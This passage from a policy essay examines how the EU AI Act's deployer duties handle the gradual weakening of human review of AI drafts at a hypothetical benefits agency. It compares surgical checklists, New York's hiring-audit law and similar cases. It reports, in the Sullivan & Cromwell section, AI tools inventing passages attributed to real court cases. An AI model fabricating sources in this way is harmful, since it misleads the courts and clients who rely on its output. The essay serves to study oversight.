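The literacy duty in Article 4 is the only one in the table that already applies to the agency. It originally required deployers to ensure, as best they could, that staff had "a sufficient level" of understanding of AI. Under the amended text, deployers must take measures to support that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Commission had proposed to drop the duty on organizations. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes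 the amendment as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the old wording already allowed for best efforts.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects that organizations will comply by documenting their training and awareness programs and will not have to certify anyone's competence. Even the stricter version of the requirement would have done little to slow drift, because training does not prevent automation bias.

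### The deployer's duties, one by one

Article 26 contains the main duties for organizations that use high-risk systems. Each could slow some kind of drift.

| Duty | Drift it could slow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system as the provider's instructions say | Dropping a check that the instructions require | Vague instructions require little |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Leaving posts empty, or appointing reviewers who can't overrule anything | No minimum staffing, time per case or catch rate |
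| Make sure input data is relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it | Extending the system to files it wasn't built for | Says nothing about how people use the output |
| Monitor the system, following the instructions | Missing a fault or a bad update | Covers the system's operation, not the reviewers' |
| Notify the provider and regulator of a risk, and suspend use | Carrying on after a warning | Somebody has to recognize the warning |
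| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Losing the evidence of what went wrong | Early records may be gone before anyone needs them |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using a system on them | Introducing monitoring of staff without their knowledge | Applies before use, not as the use changes |
| Inform people when AI makes, or helps make, a decision about them | Errors that nobody appeals | People may still assume the decision is right |

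Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU database, and may not use it if it isn't. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law, so the strength of the duty for banks depends on those rules.

The strongest duty on the list is to suspend use. It applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. When a caseworker raised the seasonal-income error in month sixteen, the team leader asked for proof. The law requires less than proof, and a specific fault that wrongly denies people benefits would probably meet its standard. The agency would then have had to tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend its use of the system.

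But the deployer could hardly have stopped using the AI, because it no longer had enough caseworkers to decide every application by hand. The Act requires deployers to stop in an emergency, but it doesn't require them to stay able to work without the AI. A manager who knows how disruptive stopping would be also has a reason not to look closely at a caseworker's warning.

The duty to suspend use doesn't clearly cover the other half of the agency's problem, caseworkers approving drafts unread, because it concerns risks that arise when people follow the instructions. If caseworkers do this in spite of the instructions, the agency has broken its duty to follow the instructions, but that breach doesn't by itself require it to suspend use.

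Six months of logs would also be too little. If the benefits agency kept only the minimum, its logs at month sixteen would go back to about month ten. Its review had weakened well before then, so it would have no logs from when the review still worked. The law requires organizations to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a system up for renewal each year, that should mean keeping the first months' logs at least until the first renewal.

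The duty to inform people could help uncover errors that staff miss, because applicants who would otherwise assume a refusal was correct would learn that AI had helped make it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that they could also obtain an explanation and complain to the regulator. A seasonal worker who earned nothing all winter would notice a problem if the explanation mentioned "income of €2,000 a month".

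### Automation bias is the provider's problem

The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The systems must also enable these people "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

This provision requires providers to supply the system in a way that makes awareness of automation bias possible, but nobody has to show that a caseworker is aware of the bias in week 60, or that awareness helps. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI. The paper treats this as the failure that the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent". That seems right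 for a rule limited to awareness, though a provider could do more than warn users.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) applies the provision to recruitment software by asking whether the software offers several possible answers instead of a single prediction, whether it reveals information in stages, and whether more than one person oversees each case. If the agency's software had revealed information in stages, it could have kept the draft closed until the caseworker had opened the file and entered the applicant's income. The team leader would then have had to ask the provider to change the software before dropping the original reading order.

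Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss how hard it is to enforce a duty about awareness of automation bias and suggest that technical standards refer to current research on it. A standard could then favor designs that reduced missed errors in tests.

Article 14 also affects deployers indirectly. A provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. If the provider's instructions require deployers to test reviewers with planted errors every quarter, Article 26 makes that test a legal duty. If they only call for a qualified person to check the output, the agency can comply by doing very little. A provider that markets its software as saving staff time has a reason to prefer the less demanding instructions, although stricter ones would help it shift blame to the deployer when something goes wrong.

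### The fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a stand-alone system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications normally doesn't have to do this assessment, although its system is high-risk.

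The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer sends the results to the regulator on a standard form, but doesn't have to wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or use the provider's. The 2026 amendment also lets it copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but makes it easier to complete the assessment without asking anyone who handles the cases.

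The closest the Act comes to an expiry date is its requirement to state how long the system will be in use. The agency would have written "twelve months". When the pilot ran past that, the assessment would have been out of date and the agency would have had to update it. But it could have just changed "twelve months" to "indefinitely" and kept the system running, as in Canada.

A deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed. This works for deliberate changes, such as the extension to renewals in month fifteen, but badly for drift, which people inside the organization tend not to recognize as change. The team leader who let caseworkers open the draft first had probably never seen the assessment, and the official who wrote it would not have heard about the new habit. The law would be stronger if it required deployers to keep tracking errors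 and complaints while they use a system, and to revise the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the setting, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends.

Several privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) described doing such assessments, and one said their organization had opposing teams attack and defend an AI system. Another worried about "invading some other team's scope", and the paper also reports particular concern about the difficulty of measuring risks to human rights. The benefits agency could measure at least one such risk by calculating the share of seasonal workers it wrongly refuses, but the list of required contents doesn't include an error rate.

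### The benefits agency under the Act

If all these duties had applied to the agency from its first day with the system, letting caseworkers open the draft before the file would have been a breach only if it went against the provider's instructions. The same is true of cutting the second officer's rechecks, because the Act requires a second person's confirmation only for certain kinds of biometric identification. In both cases the agency should have updated its assessment, but it could have gone ahead with the change.

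The regulator would have had a better case in month nine, when the agency left posts empty and cut the time for each file. Reviewers must have "the necessary support", and those without time to read the file don't seem to have it. Approving renewals in batches would be harder still to defend, since a caseworker who hasn't opened a case can't sensibly override the decision. Even so, the regulator would have to persuade a court that the support was inadequate, and the law gives no number for how much is enough.

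The Act also does not require most of the countermeasures that might have caught the problem earlier. The agency has no duty to test whether its reviewers detect errors. It must assign competent people, but it could show their competence with certificates from their original training, even if they now catch fewer errors.

The Act also doesn't require organizations to practice working without the AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to override and stop the system, but that doesn't ensure they can do the work themselves afterward. Permission to use the system never expires, and no independent unit has to approve a change in human review.

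The Act gives dissenters some protection by extending the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That law forbids retaliation and normally entitles them to feedback within three months. But a caseworker who thinks the software averages income over the wrong months would be reporting a fault, which isn't necessarily a breach. The caseworker would have a stronger claim to protection after telling the agency about the risk and seeing it fail to suspend the system, because that failure would be a breach. Few caseworkers will know this, so the agency would still need an ordinary channel for dissent.

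### Should the duties be more specific?

Open-ended duties have an advantage when the technology changes every few months. A rule written in 2024 that required a test with 100 planted errors might suit the agency's drafting software but be unsuitable for an AI agent that handles a whole case by itself. Words such as "necessary" and "appropriate" let regulators demand more as they learn more. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deployer's duty to take organizational measures could already cover planning oversight in advance and continuing it while the system runs.

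Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. If regulators adopted that definition, a deployer would have to measure what its reviewers catch to prove that its oversight was effective. Regulators could then require re-baselining without changing the law.

Deployers can also read the same words narrowly. An agency could name an overseer, file a training certificate, store the logs and submit the assessment while its caseworkers approve drafts without reading them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes deployers' oversight duties as minimal compared with the design rules for providers. Oversight rules in other fields have often become formalities like this, and vague rules make it hard to prove that anything is wrong.

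Fines may not be enough to prevent drift. A deployer that breaches its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Suppose a firm saves €500,000 a year by leaving ten reviewers' posts empty, and its maximum fine is €15 million. Even if every fine were the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 1 in 30 each year for the expected fine to outweigh the savings. That chance depends on whether regulators can detect weak review, and they won't see it in documents.

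The benefits agency has even less reason to fear a fine, since each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined at all. Countries also set the penalty for skipping the fundamental-rights assessment, because that breach isn't on the Act's list of those that carry the €15 million ceiling. But an order to stop using the system might worry the director more than a fine would.

The best solution is probably to keep the law general and make the guidance specific. For instance, the guidance could say that an organization that uses AI for decisions about people's income should have measured its reviewers' catch rate within the past year. Deployers could choose how to measure it, but they could no longer satisfy the duty with a certificate.

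### Who is ready

That guidance doesn't exist yet. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline, though it does set one for guidelines on AI in regulated products. On May 19, 2026, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These help an organization decide whether it has duties but don't explain how to oversee a system.

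The technical standards are late too. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one standard by then, on how providers should manage quality. The others were still in development, so a provider designing an oversight screen to counter automation bias had no finished standard to follow.

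National regulators will supervise most deployers, including the benefits agency, and some countries have been slow to appoint them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed its supervisor by August 6, 2026, four days after most of the Act began to apply. In October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). An understaffed regulator will find it easier to check whether an assessment exists than to rework 300 benefits decisions.

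*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that if anything determines whether a human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. When the agency next negotiates with its provider, it could ask for the instructions for use to include the original reading order, a minimum time per file and a quarterly test with planted errors. Following these instructions would be good practice at first, and a legal duty once Article 26 applied to the system. A later director could still ask the provider to remove these requirements, but would have to do so in writing, and the request would be difficult to explain to a regulator.

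## Why do safeguards turn into paperwork, and what slows it?

If the benefits agency got a reading order and a quarterly test written into its provider's instructions, ignoring them could eventually become illegal. Caseworkers could still obey the reading order by opening each file first, then approving the draft without reading any of the file. This is ritual compliance, in which staff carry out a safeguard's visible steps after it has stopped affecting decisions. It can be harder to detect than the agency's original drift because the records stay complete, whereas managers left a gap in the calendar when they cancelled the day without AI.

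### How a safeguard empties out

Organizations often write a rule after somebody gets hurt, and if the rule works, people gradually forget why they needed it. Wilbanks and Gardenier found this pattern in a review of operating room research, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Great Article on Normalization of Deviance in the OR* (2025), a newsletter on hospital safety. Surgical teams count their sponges and instruments to avoid leaving one inside the patient. Teams rarely leave one behind, so busy staff cut corners on the count, nothing happens, and the shorter count becomes normal. The newsletter also describes an accident in which an MRI scanner's magnet pulled in a hospital bed, which crushed a nurse. A metal detector failed to warn the staff, who had been skipping the daily and weekly checks that the manufacturer recommended.

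Managers and inspectors also tend to check what they can see. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures loosely connected to the daily work. A school or hospital gains legitimacy from having the right committees and certificates, and it avoids awkward discoveries by not inspecting the work too closely. On this account, an agency that created a safeguard to satisfy a regulator already has what it wanted, so it has little reason to notice when the safeguard stops working.

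Michael Power, an accounting professor, described the inspectors' role in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread through British public services. An auditor who can't judge whether a doctor or teacher is doing good work can still check whether the organization has a quality-control system. The organization then puts its effort into producing evidence that the system exists. Neither Power nor Meyer and Rowan measured how often this happens, but it could plausibly happen to the countermeasures in earlier sections.

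| Safeguard | What an auditor can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Tests completed this quarter | Whether the errors have become too easy |
| Days without the AI | Days held | Whether anyone had to decide a difficult case |
| Challenge unit | Reviews finished on time | Whether the unit could have said no |
| Dissent channel | Replies sent by the deadline | Whether anyone looked at the files |
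| Sunset clause | Renewals signed | Whether the signer considered stopping |

The last two columns stop matching when time runs short. Reading a benefits file takes most of 45 minutes, but ticking a box marked "I have read the file" takes a second. A caseworker with only 34 minutes will spend less time reading. Wilbanks and Gardenier found that clinicians under heavy workloads skip the steps they consider least important, and keep skipping them after the busy period ends.

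Finally, hardly anyone has the job of removing steps that no longer do anything. In 2018 the safety researchers Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues called the result "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the actual work safer. Some clutter duplicates another form, and some applies a rule for dangerous jobs to harmless ones. Managers look responsible when they add a form after an incident, but they risk being blamed for the next incident if they remove one. Clutter also takes time from the checks that work. If the agency has added a two-minute form after each of six incidents, a caseworker with 34 minutes per case has 22 left for the file.

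Providers commonly train AI systems on people's feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into the system through that training. If a tired caseworker approves a draft without reading it, the approval looks the same in the data as a careful one, so it could teach the next version that a wrong draft was right.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is the best-studied example of a safeguard that may have turned into paperwork. It has 19 items in three parts, which the surgical team goes through before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The checklist is also supposed to get people talking, so that a nurse who has noticed a problem mentions it.

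*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes how Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Within weeks, Britain's National Health Service began a national program to adopt the checklist, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide eventually used it or expressed interest.

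Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry made hospitals publish the percentage of operations in which staff used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals during three months before each adopted a checklist and three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
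|---|---|---|
| Hospitals adopted the checklist | In a research program, 2007–08 | Across a whole province, 2008–10 |
| Operations before adoption | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Unplanned returns to the operating room became less common, but deep-vein blood clots and ventilator use became slightly more common. With so many outcomes tested, chance would produce a few such changes in both directions.

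One explanation is that Ontario's staff filled in the checklist without really using it. Almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Typically a coordinator at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether each team had completed it. The Hospitalist covered the study and an accompanying editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

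Reports from other places make that suspicion reasonable. Hospitals in Colorado called the checklist standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated that teams used it inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore had trained observers record what teams did in 854 operations at ten hospitals, and found that compliance fell short. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, write that hospitals often underuse the checklist or use it poorly, which probably limits how much harm it prevents.

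But nobody watched the Ontario teams during the months that Urbach and colleagues studied. The near-perfect figures date from the first half of 2013, more than two years after the last hospital adopted the checklist, so they don't show how staff used it at the start. Urbach and colleagues also reasoned that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were probably more enthusiastic about it. Those hospitals should have improved more if half-hearted use explained the disappointing result, but they didn't.

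The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It was a before-and-after comparison at eight hospitals in a safety program, and 1.5 percent of 3,733 patients is only about 56 deaths. Outcomes improved even though teams didn't complete every item. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture caused the improvement.

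Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. About 61 percent went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery. But lower risk can't fully explain the smaller effect. Among patients who stayed in the hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 percent, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, so there was as much room to improve. It fell to 1.58 percent, a drop of 8 percent, compared with nearly half in the eight hospitals.

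The Ontario study also doesn't show that the checklist was useless. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. That range excludes an effect as large as the one in 2009, but a 20 percent reduction would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months.

Later evidence is more favorable. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarizes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to Scotland's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. They linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among other patients. The comparison with other patients makes this study stronger than the Ontario one. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, so the rest of the program may explain much of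 the fall. Deaths fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist and by 0.019 afterward, perhaps because enthusiasm faded or fewer avoidable deaths were left. *Safety of surgery*, which appraises the meta-analyses of checklist studies, reports that they consistently found fewer deaths and complications, but rates overall confidence in them as critically low.

Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies to match the 2009 result combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system. Training can't fully explain the difference, because 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals also ran a special program or course when they introduced the checklist. Perhaps the courses taught staff how to fill in the form but not how to speak up. The checklist probably saves lives where teams use it to talk to one another, but nobody could tell from Ontario's published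 percentages where that was happening.

### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. They must post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posing as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

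The missing audits might suggest that many employers are breaking the law, but nobody can tell. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers can decide for themselves that their recruiters don't use the software in any of these ways. Others might have no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that their lawyers would rather not publish. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

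The law thus relies on employers to describe their own human review accurately. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that admitted to depending on it would need an audit. The definition also handles drift badly. The law does not cover an employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. If the recruiters get used to following the score, the law starts to apply without anyone noticing.

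Even the published audits are limited evidence that the tools are fair. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Anything lower is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and still comply, but the figures might help someone sue. The fine for one continuing violation can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with bad results might prefer to risk the fine.

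More audits have appeared since, though not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they could find by early November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

Enforcement had also become a formality. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the test complaints that the comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had a workbook for these reviews and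 access to the city's technology experts, but they had used neither.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Enforcement now seems likely to improve, but the department will have trouble acting against employers that say their recruiters make the decisions.

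### Oversight that people can't perform

Many governments have made the same assumption about human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents, including 23 laws or bills and eight sets of official guidance. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

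Requiring a human to oversee an algorithm is appealing because it seems to let officials apply rules consistently and still make allowances for individual circumstances. Officials have always had to choose between the two. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that the overseer can do the job, and that most research suggests people can't do it reliably. The policies that do cite research mostly express doubts about human oversight. Green also objects that the requirement does harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved it.

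Green found the 41 policy documents in this review by searching rather than sampling, and ten of them concern just two controversial types of American risk-scoring tool. The claim that reviewers "can't do it reliably" is also too strong for some work. Airport screeners catch most planted weapons, and radiologists working with AI find more cancers. But the claim seems about right as a default assumption for an office that has never measured its reviewers.

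Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the algorithm. This reverses the burden of proof, which improves on a rule that only requires human oversight. But the benefits agency would have passed, because its caseworkers caught nine in ten wrong drafts when the pilot began. The trouble came later, so the agency would need to produce the evidence again each year. A written justification can also become another document to file, and San Diego's experience shows what can happen when one council has to approve everything.

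### A law firm with a rule against this

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a federal bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for an emergency motion that contained invented material. According to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, the firm listed around three dozen errors. Some were passages that AI seems to have made up and attributed to real cases, and others were clerical mistakes.

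Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told the judge in a letter that its lawyers could not use AI tools until they had finished two training modules, "completion of which is tracked and verified". They were told in training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. On this motion the lawyers didn't follow the firm's policy, and a separate review of legal citations also missed the errors.

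The firm kept track of who had finished the training, but in its letter it mentions no similar record of who had checked which citation. This is the substitution Power described, and it happened at a firm with plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful. The lawyers may have been short of time, since they were filing an emergency motion, though the firm doesn't offer that as an excuse. The partner in charge learned of the errors on a Thursday evening, and by Saturday the firm had rechecked everything it had filed in the case and sent the judge corrections, so its people were able to find the mistakes once they looked.

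This is only one case, and it became public because the opposing lawyers read the motion carefully. A benefits office has no opposing counsel to read its decisions that way. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Much of that growth could come from more people using AI and reporting errors, and many entries involve small firms or people without a lawyer.

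### What slows the decay

Several remedies are good at revealing that a safeguard has become a formality, but there is much less evidence that any of them prevents this.

One countermeasure is to **measure outcomes instead of completion**. The Ontario study is the best argument for this, because the hospitals' completion figures did not reveal that the benefit might be small. It also shows that rare outcomes are hard to use. The median hospital in the study did 654 operations in three months, which at the provincial average means about five deaths. If a safeguard halved that to two or three, the hospital couldn't distinguish the improvement from luck. None of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant change in deaths. An office should therefore measure something that happens more often, such as errors found when an officer reworks a random sample of decisions. Completion records are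 still worth keeping, because they can reveal that a safeguard has stopped altogether.

**Surprise tests** can slow this drift by exposing failures that routine records miss. The comptroller's phone calls did this, and anyone at the department could have made them. Without such checks, a complaints line that loses three calls in four makes it look as though the city has few complaints. Among tests of this kind, threat image projection at airports has the best evidence behind it. But surprise tests also become less effective once local staff learn when to expect them.

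**Outsiders can sample the work.** There is fairly good evidence that this exposes problems, since the comptroller's auditors and the city's staff examined the same 32 companies and reached very different results. But outsiders have to look at the work itself, because reviewing certificates and logs instead would add another layer of paperwork. Wilbanks and Gardenier concluded that finding normalized shortcuts often takes someone who watches the work as it happens and looks for them, because the people involved usually don't see anything wrong, sometimes even after someone points it out.

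A small sample is often enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the agency's records show that caseworkers read the file first in 99 percent of cases, but the true figure is 60 percent. An observer who watches ten randomly chosen reviews has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least two lapses. If the records were accurate, the chance would be less than 1 percent. People behave better when someone is watching, so the observed compliance rate will probably still be too high. Checking finished work avoids that problem. If 6 of the 60 citations in a legal filing are wrong, a lawyer from another team who checks 20 at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

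**Varying the exercise** has the weakest support. There seems to be no trial showing that people take a varied drill or checklist more seriously, though the idea makes sense because people can get used to a test, as the airport screeners may have done. Variation also makes results harder to compare over time, so the agency could draw half of each test from its original pool of planted errors and invent the other half.

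One countermeasure is to **delete checks that catch nothing**. Rae and Provan make a strong case that useless steps accumulate, and the Swedish mammography trial showed that an organization can cut back a check carefully. It is reasonable to hope that staff would then do the remaining checks better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An empty record is also weaker evidence than it looks that a check is unnecessary. If a check has found nothing in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 20 wrong decisions a week at the benefits agency. The staff might also have stopped looking, so before the agency deletes a check, it should plant some errors to see whether staff catch them. Some checks should stay even if they never find anything. A hospital's metal detector may go years without stopping anyone from taking a dangerous object near the scanner,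 but one failure can kill. Such safeguards need regular testing, which the staff in the MRI accident had let lapse.

The agency could give every safeguard a named owner who must explain once a year what problems it caught, or show that it would have caught one had it occurred. Anyone who wanted to add a form would have to say which existing form it replaced. The challenge unit is a natural choice to settle disputes, provided its own reviews must be justified the same way.

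Patient Safety Solutions adds that telling people to stop taking a shortcut doesn't deal with the reason they took it, a point managers tend to skip. The agency's caseworkers will go on ticking the box as long as a proper reading takes 45 minutes and the schedule allows 34, even if the agency observes them, tests them by surprise and publishes the results.
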